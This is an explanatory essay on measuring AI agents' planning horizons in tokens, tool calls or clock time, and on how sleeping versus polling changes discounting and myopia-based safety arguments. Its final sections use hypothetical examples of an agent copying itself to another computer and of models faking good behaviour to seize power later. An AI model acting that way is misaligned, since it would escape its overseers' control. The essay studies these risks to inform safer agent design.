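# What counts as an AI agent's planning horizon when it can wait

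## What a planning horizon is and why waiting makes it ambiguous

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. The natural unit is the move in chess and the year in saving for retirement. AI agents built on large language models have no single natural unit. Their horizon could be measured in tokens (roughly, the words or parts of words the model reads and writes), in actions such as running commands, searching the web or editing files, or in clock time. An agent sometimes takes hundreds of actions without a person stepping in, but it can also wait. For example, it may start a six-hour computation, sleep until it finishes and then act on the result. Such a run uses few tokens and actions but takes hours. This difference matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to limit the danger from AI agents by keeping them short-sighted, while others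 design tests for harm that unfolds over long periods.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs a loop that turns that text into actions. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes one pass of this loop, in which the harness sends the model the history of the run and requests the next operations. The model returns tool calls, such as a request to run a command. The harness carries them out, adds the results to the history and begins the next pass. The history has to fit in the context window, the number of tokens the model can take in at once, so in long runs the harness may summarize or discard older material.

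Much of the vocabulary of horizons comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores what happened. A policy is the strategy for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) names a long planning horizon as one reason training can take enormous amounts of data. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or a time-out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction with a user. One session may include several episodes, and one episode may span several sessions.

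Most tool calls are blocking calls. As Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, the model stops generating text until the tool returns. The result then follows directly after the request in the history, so a call that took a day looks the same as one that took a second unless something in the history records the time. In ordinary training, the environment waits too. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that "for Large Language Model (LLM) agents, time is frozen", because the agent's surroundings change only when it acts, however long it reasons. They trained a small model on turn-based versions of two video games, then let the games keep running while it reasoned. Under the tightest time limit, the model lost at least 97% of its reward. They set that limit in tokens, which track clock time closely while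 a model is writing but don't measure how long an agent sleeps, because a sleeping agent generates none.

An asynchronous job is work that continues after the agent has started it and moved on. In Feng and colleagues' system, a tool call immediately returns a placeholder, and the model carries on until it needs the actual result. The coding agent in *Sema Code* (2026) hands long shell commands to a background manager, which adds a notice to the agent's context when a command finishes. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to handle the time between a job's start and finish. The harness can block until the job is done. The agent can poll, or repeatedly check whether the job has finished, but each check adds a nearly useless observation to the context window. Or the agent can estimate how long the job will take and sleep for that long.

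### One run, several lengths

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls and writes 20,000 tokens. Thirty-nine of the calls take 30 seconds each, including the model's writing time. The other is a sleep command that lasts six hours while a job runs. The short calls add up to 19.5 minutes, so the whole run lasts 6 hours 19.5 minutes. At the end, the agent earns a reward of 100.

If the agent polls every 30 seconds instead of sleeping, it makes 720 checks in six hours, which brings the number of calls to 39 + 720 = 759. If each check uses 500 tokens, the average per call in the first run, the total is 379,500 tokens.

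| Measure | Agent sleeps once | Agent polls every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 379,500 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 759 |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-clock time | 6 h 19.5 min | 6 h 19.5 min |

Both runs in the table do the same job, earn the same reward and finish at the same moment. In the sleeping run, one of the 40 calls takes up 95% of the elapsed time. The polling run's token total is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the length of each check. At 50 tokens per check, the total would be 55,500.

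The token count also depends on whether it includes what the model reads. The model rereads the history on every call. If the history grows by 500 tokens per call and the harness discards nothing, the sleeping agent rereads 390,000 tokens over the run and the polling agent about 144 million. Real agents also read far more than they write. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces one production session in which the model wrote 151 tokens at its last step after reading 166,721.

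Hunt and colleagues simulated several ways of waiting for jobs that lasted between ten minutes and a day. An agent that polled every 15 minutes and kept its full history used 273 tokens on the shortest job and 152,025 on the longest. In their own design, the agent ends its turn and a message wakes it when the job is done. This used about 920 tokens regardless of the job's length. A plain script that watched the job and then called the agent used about 205, also regardless of length. They assumed that no single call could last longer than 60 minutes. Under that limit, the agent in the example would need to sleep six times, and its run would have 45 calls.

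Even the number of calls depends on which calls are counted. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor web pages, includes a tool that the agent calls with a condition and a maximum waiting time. Software then watches the page, reloads it every few minutes and queries a language model about changes, so one call by the agent may involve many calls to the model. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, calls that check the current state, record notes or run Python don't count toward the step limit.

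Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) count timesteps and decisions separately in *Let it Cook*. They add a waiting action to the usual model of sequential choice, which commits the agent to doing nothing for a set number of timesteps, and they train agents to make as few decisions as possible without doing worse at the task. With timesteps of 30 seconds, both runs in the table last 759 timesteps, but the sleeping agent makes 40 decisions and the polling agent makes 759. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives the number of decision stages as H = T/δ, where T is the physical duration and δ is the time between decisions, so halving δ doubles H without changing T. In the example, polling every 15 seconds would bring the polling agent to 1,479 calls in the same 6 hours 19.5 minutes.

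Long waits are common, though many are for people. Across 35,037 coding-agent sessions from a single day, Chang and colleagues found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. Harness designers try to keep agents from checking on work during such pauses. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) prints the instructions for a wake-up tool, which warn the agent that polling is wasted on work the harness already tracks, because the harness will restart the agent when that work finishes.

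### Four distances that share a name

The word "horizon" is ambiguous even when the unit is fixed, because researchers use it for at least four things.

One meaning of "planning horizon" is how late an outcome can come and still affect the agent's choices. Reinforcement learning usually expresses this through a discount factor, a number that shrinks the value of a reward for each unit of delay. *AIXIjs* (2017) uses discounting to define an effective horizon as how far ahead an agent must look to take in all but a chosen small share of the reward available to it. The unit of delay matters when an agent can wait. An agent that ignores anything more than an hour away has no reason to start a six-hour job, but one that ignores anything more than 50 calls away may have an excellent reason if it plans to sleep while the job runs, because sleeping uses few calls.

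An agent can care about a distant outcome without being able to foresee it or carry out the steps that lead there. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models an investor and a trustee whose discount factors are set to 1, so late rewards count in full, but who look only zero, two or seven steps ahead. *POMRL* (2022) similarly separates the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the result. An agent with little data about its environment can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it is judged on, because its long-range predictions are poor. For language-model agents, the practical limit is often execution, because they lose track of earlier decisions or declare a half-finished job done. Researchers commonly express this ability as the length of task an agent can complete, measured by the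 time a skilled person would need, which adds another unit for measuring horizons.

A planning horizon can also mean the distance over which training carries reward back to the actions that earned it. In the example, a reward of 100 arrives at the end, and training has to determine whether starting the job hours earlier contributed to it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives an approximate limit for training that uses only the final outcome: ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps, where n is the number of samples, Δ² is the signal strength and η sets how quickly the trace of an early step fades. In a simulation of 40-step runs with n = 1,000 and Δ² = 9, the limit was about 26 steps for η = 0.7 and about 41 for η = 0.8. If each tool call is a step, 41 steps cover the sleeping agent's entire run but only the last 20.5 minutes of the polling agent's. This assumes that an idle check blurs the trace as much as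 any other step, which may well be too pessimistic. The distance over which training can assign credit also differs from the span over which it puts pressure on the model to optimize, which some safety arguments call the incentivized episode.

Finally, "horizon" can mean how long a test runs. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a problem's horizon is the number of stages over which performance is evaluated. It can be finite, infinite, or indefinite if the agent continues until it reaches a goal and nobody knows in advance how many stages that will take. Benchmarks for language-model agents set or report it in different units. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), runs in UltraHorizon average more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, contrast Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business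 whose runs exceed 20 million tokens, with RE-Bench, which sets clock-time limits of up to eight hours. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues for using tokens because clock time mixes the model's speed with delays elsewhere in the system, and because several agents working in parallel can do far more in an hour than one. Tokens are a good unit for comparing methods on equal computing effort, but they don't help us find out what an agent does after six hours of waiting.

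An agent may also do very little during a long run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that sent its question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so the length of a run often reflects the agent's mistakes more than what the task requires.

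Research on tool calling uses the term even more narrowly. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) define the planning horizon as the number of steps an agent plans before it executes any of them. A single-step agent chooses one call, looks at the result and chooses the next. A full-horizon agent plans the whole sequence first and replans only if a call fails. On questions that required looking up facts in databases and Wikipedia, they found no statistical evidence that the single-step agents were more accurate, and the full-horizon agents used two to three times fewer tokens. By this definition, an agent that planned all 40 calls of the example in advance would have a horizon of 40, and one that chose them one at a time would have a horizon of 1. Yet the second agent may start the six-hour job only because of what it will do with the result, so its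 choices can depend on consequences six hours away even though it plans one call at a time.

The confusion starts because each of these distances can be stated in tokens, calls, episodes or hours. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead from the start of its run would reach the final reward if it sleeps but not if it polls, although the reward arrives at the same minute in both runs. A test with a limit of 100 calls would let the sleeping agent finish but cut the polling agent off less than an hour after its start. If a developer caps training episodes at 50 calls, hoping to produce an agent that ignores the distant future, an episode can still include consequences that arrive six hours later, or six days later if the harness allows a sleep that long.

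## Discounting when actions take different amounts of time

Discounting multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of delay. If rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on arrive one unit apart, their total value at the start is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth 99 after one unit of delay, 90.4 after ten and 36.6 after a hundred. At γ = 1, delay makes no difference. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and some experiments use this setting to train short-sighted models. In textbook problems every action takes one unit of time, so it doesn't matter whether γ applies per action or per unit of time, but it matters a great deal for an agent that can sleep for six hours in a single call.

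### Effective horizons in calls and in minutes

A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) units, or 100 units at γ = 0.99, though 37% of the discounted value of a steady stream of rewards lies beyond that point. The horizon can also be defined as the time after which at most a small chosen share ε of the total weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this as ln ε / ln γ units, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, half of the weight falls within 69 units and 95% within 299. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the halfway point and estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

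If the unit is a tool call, a horizon of 100 units covers the sleeping agent's 40-call run. If the unit is 30 seconds, the same horizon is 50 minutes, and the reward at the end of the run is more than seven times that far away.

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, the number of steps taken, from physical time. It studies agents that act at a fixed rate, such as 10 or 50 times a second. The horizon in physical time is about δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the length of a step and γ is the discount factor, so an agent that acts more often with the same γ looks less far ahead. With γ = 0.99 per call, an agent that polls every 30 seconds looks about 50 minutes ahead, and one that polls every 15 seconds looks about 25 minutes ahead. Adjusting γ to the step length keeps the horizon roughly the same, so 0.99 per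 30 seconds becomes about 0.995 per 15 seconds.

Rescaling γ fixes the horizon but doesn't make the agent easy to train. Tallec and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and found that its performance collapsed at small time steps even with a rescaled γ. An action that lasts only an instant barely changes the total reward, so errors in the estimates hide the differences between actions. Frequent polling might cause similar trouble, because checking a six-hour job now is worth almost the same as checking it 30 seconds later.

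### Semi-Markov decision processes

A single rescaled γ works only if all steps have the same length. A semi-Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which actions can last different amounts of time, and it discounts each action by its own duration. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the rule for an action that lasts N time steps and leads from state s to state s′:

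V(s) = E[R + γᴺV(s′)]

R is the reward for the action, and E is the average over possible next states and durations. The ordinary rule has γ in place of γᴺ. Without discounting, γᴺ is 1 for any duration, so the two rules are the same and an action's length does not matter.

In continuous time, exp(−ρτ) replaces γᴺ, where τ is the action's duration and ρ is the discount rate. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, convert one form to the other with ρ = −ln γ/Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. A discount factor of 0.99 per 30-second step, for example, gives a rate of about 1.21 per hour. Their problem is when to repair a digital twin, a virtual model that engineers keep up to date with data from a physical system. Some repairs take time to work, and they propose treating such delays as part of the action's duration.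 This suits an agent that sleeps until its job is done, but is less suitable for an asynchronous job, because the agent takes other actions while the job runs and the state also has to record the job's progress.

When a duration is uncertain, the rule averages γᴺ over the possible durations instead of applying it to the average duration. For example, a job might be equally likely to take one hour or eleven. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 30 seconds, the average factor for this job is about 0.15, compared with 0.0007 for a job that always takes six hours. The agent values the uncertain job about 200 times as much, almost entirely because it might finish early. If the agent sleeps through either job in one call, discounting by calls gives both jobs the same factor.

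The result also depends on the time assigned to each reward. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose how long to wait before each action. They compare two runs that have the same actions and the same total length of six time units, but wait in different places. At γ = 0.9 the runs are worth about 6.4 and 5.1, mainly because waiting reduces the reward more in one place than in the other. Although both runs end at the same time, the final reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁵ in one and 0.9⁴ in the other, because the formula discounts a reward according to when the agent chose the wait and the action, not when the action ended. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), on assigning work to machines, also discounts each reward according to the time of the decision.

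The difference is small for short actions. But suppose the six-hour sleep is the last of the 40 calls and earns the reward of 100 directly. If the reward is dated from the start of the sleep, it is worth 67.6 even with a discount factor of 0.99 per 30 seconds, because the six hours of waiting are not discounted. The calculations below date rewards from when they arrive.

Some researchers record durations but still discount by decision. The model in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) includes the time between observations, but raises γ to the number of observations so far. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) train a planner that chooses subgoals of varying length. They discount rewards within a subgoal by time step, but discount everything after it by one fixed factor, however long the subgoal lasts.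 They describe this as an approximation that makes planning simpler and more stable, and acknowledge that it changes the agent's time preference. The change can be large. If both factors are 0.99 and a subgoal lasts 720 steps, a reward on its last step has a weight of 0.0007, while a reward one step later has a weight of 0.99.

### A reversed choice

The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent from the 40-call example can either do the six-hour job for a reward of 100 or do another task that gives a reward of 50 after ten ordinary calls, which take five minutes. The discount factor is 0.99 in both columns of values.

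| Plan | Calls | Wall-clock time | Value, discounted per call | Value, discounted per 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the job and sleep | 40 | 6 h 19.5 min | 66.9 | 0.05 |
| Start the job and poll | 759 | 6 h 19.5 min | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Do the rival task | 10 | 5 min | 45.2 | 45.2 |

An agent that discounts by calls starts the job and sleeps. An agent that discounts by time takes the rival task, because the job is then worth only about 0.05 (100 × 0.99⁷⁵⁹). The rival task is worth 45.2 under both methods, since each of its calls lasts exactly 30 seconds.

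The whole difference comes from the six hours of waiting. Under per-call discounting, one six-hour sleep multiplies the reward by 0.99, while 720 polls over the same six hours multiply it by about 0.0007. Discounting by time multiplies it by about 0.0007 in both cases. An agent that discounts per call therefore has a strong reason to sleep instead of polling, even if polling is free. If its harness has no sleep command, it takes the rival task.

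These results depend on the discount factor as well as the unit. The agent that discounts by time would choose the six-hour job if its factor were above about 0.9991 per 30 seconds, an effective horizon of about nine hours. The agent that discounts by calls would choose the rival task if its factor were below about 0.977 per call, an effective horizon of about 44 calls. A designer who wants the agent to refuse six-hour jobs could therefore use either unit, but the limit in calls stops working if the agent finds a way to do the job in fewer calls.

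### Horizons with a deadline

A deadline can take the place of discounting. *Optimal Stopping Time on Semi-Markov Processes with Finite Horizon* (Chen, Guo and Liao, 2021) models a decision maker who has a fixed amount of time and must choose when to stop. The model counts costs before the deadline in full and ignores everything after it. An action that lasts t hours reduces a remaining horizon of s hours to s − t, and the best choice depends on how much time is left.

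With a deadline eight hours away, the sleeping agent would finish with 1 hour 40.5 minutes to spare and would choose the job. If its start were delayed by more than that, it would miss the deadline, so the job would be worth nothing to it and it would take the rival task. Discounting by time produces no such sudden change, because it lowers the job's value by the same proportion no matter when the agent starts.

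An agent can make many decisions or few in the same amount of time, as the polling and sleeping runs show. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) divides the total number of time steps by the average length of an action to approximate the number of decisions. The paper derives an upper limit on regret, the reward an agent misses while learning, that falls as the number of decisions falls. Long actions can therefore make a problem easier to learn without shortening the period over which rewards count. The paper calls the number of decisions the "effective horizon", although it measures how often the agent chooses rather than how far ahead it counts rewards.

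### Payoffs that grow while the agent waits

Discounting by calls can also leave an agent with no best action when a payoff grows with time. Suppose a payoff is worth 100t/(t + 1) after t hours, so it reaches 50 after one hour and 90 after nine hours, and approaches 100 without reaching it. The agent uses one call to sleep for as long as it likes and a second call to collect the payoff. With a discount factor of 0.99 per call, a sleep of one hour is worth 49.0, a sleep of nine hours 88.2 and a sleep of 99 hours 97.0. The value keeps rising toward 98.01 as the sleep gets longer, so whatever length the agent chooses, a longer sleep would be worth more.

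Philosophers know this kind of problem from John Pollock's EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Pollock asks, "When should we drink it?" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that a best policy exists if the agent has a finite number of actions. A sleep command that accepts any length breaks this assumption. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent could then settle for a policy within a small margin of the limit. Here, coming within 0.01 of the limit takes a sleep of 9,800 hours, or more than a year.

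An agent without discounting can do even worse. In an example that Hutter summarizes as "immortal agents are lazy", an agent may collect a single reward at any step k, and the reward is (k − 1)/k. If the agent lives for m steps, it does best by waiting until the last one. As m grows without limit, the best plan is to wait at every step, so the agent never collects anything, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

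Discounting each step by a factor of 0.99 stops the agent from postponing forever. It then does best by collecting the reward at step 10 or step 11, which are worth the same. But this works only if every postponement takes a step. A single sleep command combines any number of postponements into one call, so an agent that discounts by calls applies no further discount for a longer sleep and is as willing to wait during it as Hutter's undiscounted agent.

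When the agent wakes, its choice depends on whether the payoff has a limit. If the payoff approaches 100, the agent goes back to sleep only while the payoff is below 99, because another call reduces the value by 1% and waiting can therefore yield at most 99. It will collect eventually. If the payoff grows without limit, say by 100 every hour, a long enough sleep always gains more than the 1% lost to another call, so the agent goes back to sleep every time it wakes and never collects.

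Limiting the length of each sleep restores a best choice. If no call can last longer than an hour, as in the waiting designs that Hunt and colleagues simulated, nine and ten sleeps are equally good for the payoff that approaches 100, and both beat any other number. Discounting by time also restores a best choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 30 seconds, and ignoring the few seconds that the calls themselves take, the best sleep for that payoff is about 32 minutes. Time discounting fails only if the payoff keeps growing faster than the discount shrinks it, which at this rate means it keeps doubling in less than about 34 minutes.

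### Discounting as a chance of being cut off

A discount factor can also represent risk. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. A reward 40 steps away is worth γ⁴⁰ times its full value because γ⁴⁰ is the probability that the agent will still be running to collect it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes the same idea as a possible move into a final state with no further rewards. This move has a fixed probability at each step in discrete time and happens at some rate in continuous time.

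This interpretation helps in choosing the unit, because some risks depend on the number of calls and others on elapsed time. A call may crash the program or use up the last of a budget. A machine may restart or a login may expire while the agent is asleep and making no calls. An agent that runs for hours usually faces both kinds of risk.

The two can be combined in one formula. Suppose the agent survives each call with probability γ, so it survives n calls with probability γⁿ. Suppose it also faces a constant risk ρ per hour. If t hours are divided into m short intervals, the chance of surviving all of them is about (1 − ρt/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−ρt) as m grows. If the two risks are independent, the probabilities multiply, and a reward after n calls and t hours has the weight

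γⁿ · exp(−ρt)

Setting ρ = 0 gives pure per-call discounting, and setting γ = 1 gives pure discounting by time.

With γ = 0.99 per call and ρ = 0.05 per hour, the six-hour job is worth 48.8 if the agent sleeps and 0.04 if it polls every 30 seconds. The rival task is worth 45.0, so the agent prefers to start the job and sleep. It would switch to the rival task if ρ were above about 0.063, which is roughly a 6% chance of being cut off each hour.

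At these values, the formula discounts the payoff as much for one call as for 12 minutes of waiting, so the agent should make an extra check only if the expected gain is at least as large as the loss from waiting another 12 minutes. The formula also solves the problem of the growing payoff. For the payoff that approaches 100, the best sleep is now four hours, whatever the per-call factor is.

Discounting for risk and discounting for impatience give the same values only if the agent can't change the risk. If it can, an agent that values late rewards fully but might be interrupted has a reason to prevent the interruption, while an agent that is only impatient gains nothing by making interruption less likely.

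The agent may also not know how large the risk is. Fedus and colleagues build on a result by the biologist Peter Sozou. If the agent's uncertainty about the hourly risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving t hours is 1/(1 + kt). Discounting by this chance is called hyperbolic discounting. The chance falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because an agent that has survived a long time was probably facing a low risk all along. Psychologists have found similar curves in people and animals, which are known for producing changes of mind.

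### Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, some of them would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent, because the person abandons the earlier plan without having learned anything new. The classic analysis is *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955). As Lattimore and Hutter summarize its result, an agent whose discount depends only on how far away a reward is will be time-consistent only if it discounts by the same factor for every unit of delay.

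Lattimore and Hutter extended this to discounts that also depend on the agent's age. An agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights for future rewards at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a single positive number, which doesn't change which plan is best. A deadline meets this condition because the same rewards stay inside or outside it as the agent gets older, but a window that moves with the agent does not. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that always looks two steps ahead and can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, then changes its plan when that step comes, so it never collects anything.

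A harness designer could easily build such an agent by instructing it at every call to "consider only the next eight hours", which creates a window that moves with each call. An instruction to "finish within eight hours of the start" sets a fixed deadline and causes no inconsistency.

Uncertainty about risk need not make an agent change its mind either. An agent that has survived ten hours should conclude that its risk is probably lower than it first thought. Its chance of surviving to hour 20 is now its original chance for hour 20 divided by its original chance for hour 10. The chances for all later hours are divided by the same number, so the agent passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. It becomes inconsistent only if it forgets what it has learned and applies the original curve again from the present.

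An agent that discounts by a constant factor per call is also time-consistent, even if its calls have very different lengths. With a factor of 0.99, every remaining weight has grown by 1/0.99¹⁰ after ten calls, however long they took, so the ranking of its plans stays the same. The two-rate formula is also time-consistent, because after n calls and t hours every remaining weight has been divided by the same γⁿ · exp(−ρt).

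However, the agent's discount rate per hour of clock time isn't constant. It discounts a reward six hours away by 1% if it can sleep and by more than 99.9% if it has to poll. Strotz's result doesn't apply because it covers only discounts that depend on delay alone, and this one also depends on whether the agent can sleep or has to poll.

The discount curve can even look hyperbolic when plotted against clock time. Suppose an agent waits one minute before its first check, two minutes before the second, four before the third, and keeps doubling. After n checks it has waited 2ⁿ − 1 minutes, so the discount after t minutes is (t + 1) raised to the power log₂ γ. At γ = 0.5 this is exactly 1/(t + 1), the hyperbolic curve. The agent still keeps to its plan as long as it keeps to its schedule of checks, though an observer who measures its discounting in minutes might expect it to change its mind.

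The agent may still appear to change its mind when the harness changes. Suppose a developer shortens the longest allowed sleep just after the agent has decided on the six-hour job. With a limit of one hour, the run takes 45 calls and the job is worth 63.6, so the agent goes ahead. With a limit of 30 seconds, the run takes 759 calls and the agent drops the job for the rival task, although the job would still finish at the same time and earn the same reward. The agent is consistent, because it has learned that the job will take more calls, but a developer who thinks in hours would see no reason for the switch.

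A long sleep can serve as a commitment for an inconsistent agent. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that expects to become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to bind itself to a plan. An agent that polls 720 times could abandon its job at any poll, but if it sleeps for six hours instead, it can't reconsider until it wakes.

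## Arguments that short horizons make AI safer, and the units they assume

An agent that gives no weight to distant rewards has no reason to work toward them, and some AI safety researchers hope to make use of this. They worry about an AI that behaves well while people can still correct it, and later deceives them or seizes power. To follow such a plan, the agent usually has to put in effort, give up reward or risk getting caught now for a benefit that comes later.

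Whether the argument works depends on whether the agent discounts by elapsed time or by call. The rival task from the discounting example gives a reward of 50 after ten ordinary calls. Suppose the agent could instead spend part of those calls copying itself to another computer, which would reduce its reward for the task to 30 but let it collect 10,000 thirty days later. An agent that discounts by 0.99 per 30 seconds values the later reward at practically zero, so it does the task honestly. An agent that discounts by 0.99 per call can sleep for thirty days in one call, so it values copying itself at about 9,000 and doing the task honestly at 45.

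The safety argument works only if the horizon is measured in clock time, because gaining power takes time in the world however few calls the agent makes. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs will fake good behavior in training to gain power later, gives an example in which no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. A model that cares only about outcomes within a shorter period then has no incentive to support a takeover. It might report another AI's plans for one if that earned it more reward within that period.

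A shorter horizon isn't always safer, however. An agent with good goals and a one-year horizon might use up resources that people will need the year after. A very capable agent with bad goals might do great harm within hours, so a one-day horizon would give little protection. How short the horizon needs to be depends on how much the agent can do per hour.

### Definitions of myopia

Researchers call this kind of short-sightedness myopia. Under the strictest definition, time-limited myopia, the agent has a discount factor of zero, so it counts only the reward for its current step. Some writers call this a discount *rate* of zero, which is confusing because to an economist a rate of zero means delay doesn't reduce a reward's value.

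In a simple test, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and reduces its reward in the next by 10. Refusing to press has the same structure as deception, even though it looks sensible, because the agent gives up reward now to have more later. Researchers who want myopic agents therefore want them to press reliably. With a discount factor of γ per episode, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so the agent presses whenever γ is below 0.1.

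A discount factor of zero makes an agent value only the current step's reward, but it doesn't determine how long that step lasts. If a step is one call, the agent may still be willing to sleep for a week, because a reward that arrives when the call returns counts in full. If a step is 30 seconds, the same reward is 20,160 steps away and the agent gives it no weight.

A broader definition lets each decision weight rewards differently. Let f(n, i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. Under time-limited myopia, f(n, i) is 1 if i = n and 0 otherwise. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 if n and i belong to the same episode and 0 otherwise. The agent counts as myopic if no single set of weights fits all its decisions.

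Such an agent will refuse some Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit some decisions and harm none. Carlsmith describes an agent that can either take a reward of 1 each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. If it always gives, it earns 10 instead of 1 on every day after the first, but an agent that counts only today's reward never gives. (The first day's agent would lose 1, so the change is a strict Pareto improvement only if something makes up that loss.)

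This definition measures the horizon in decisions, so it matters whether the agent polls or sleeps. An agent that counts only the current call's reward will stop polling at the first check if each check carries a small penalty. The same agent will wait if a single long sleep call returns with the reward, because the penalty and the reward then belong to one decision.

These definitions can describe how developers train a model or how the trained model makes choices, and myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic model. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "myopia" in a different sense, for training methods that satisfy users' immediate preferences at the expense of their long-term well-being, and argues for longer horizons. Developers could in principle keep a model short-sighted and still serve users' long-term well-being by doing the looking ahead themselves. For example, they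 could reward a tutoring model for answers that they expect to help a student next year, without wanting the model itself to pursue results that far ahead. Whether the model would stay short-sighted under such rewards is one of the main disputes about myopic training.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

In practice, people usually hope for a model that cares about nothing beyond its current training episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers have chosen to call an episode and reward at its end. An incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring consequences.

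The second definition depends on how training changes a model. After the model acts, training computes gradients, which are small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that make high-reward behavior more likely. Suppose the model acts at noon, and its action's effects at 12:05 can change the gradients but its effects at 1:00 can't. Training then penalizes the model for ignoring the effects at 12:05 but not for ignoring those at 1:00.

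This doesn't stop the model from caring about 1:00. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might instead learn to maximize gold coins over all time, which could earn just as much reward in training. The incentivized episode is still ten minutes long, because a model that ignored everything after those ten minutes could have earned the same reward.

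The incentivized episode can't be longer than the whole training run, and it may be far shorter. If training starts on January 1 and ends on July 1, no gradient can depend on consequences more than six months after the action. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have already happened by the time of the update, so rewarding an action today for its predicted effects next year doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode.

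Developers can easily mistake an intuitive episode for an incentivized one. In the daily choice example, they might call each day an episode and assume that training never encourages the agent to give. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods do learn to take the 1, but Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which agents trained with another common method sometimes learned to give. Selecting among trained agents can have a similar effect. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favor agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for it.

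One reader, commenting on Carlsmith's text, suggests a more physical definition, in which an episode covers everything on a causal path from the agent's action to its reward. An episode would then extend through space as well as time. If an agent started a job on a rented server, the episode would include the server and last at least until the result affected the reward. This definition is useful for checking a harness because an engineer can trace such paths without knowing anything about the model's goals.

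### When one call lasts a week

Suppose an agent in training starts an experiment on Monday, sleeps for a week in a single call and earns a reward that depends on the result. Training penalizes it for ignoring what happens next Monday, so the incentivized episode is at least a week long, even though the agent made only a few calls and wrote only a few hundred tokens.

A limit on calls becomes a limit on time only if each call has a maximum length. Let N be the largest number of calls in an episode, L the longest a call can last, g the delay between the last call and the moment when training uses the reward, and T the length of the training run. The incentivized episode can then be no longer than

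min(N × L + g, T)

if each episode earns its own reward and no outer layer of selection looks further ahead. With 50 calls of at most 30 seconds and no delay in grading, the limit is 25 minutes. If a call can last an hour, it is 50 hours. If a call can last a week, it is 50 weeks, which is longer than Carlsmith's six-month training run, so the length of training becomes the limit. Twenty-six week-long sleeps are enough to reach the six months in his takeover example, fewer calls than the agent in the 40-call example makes.

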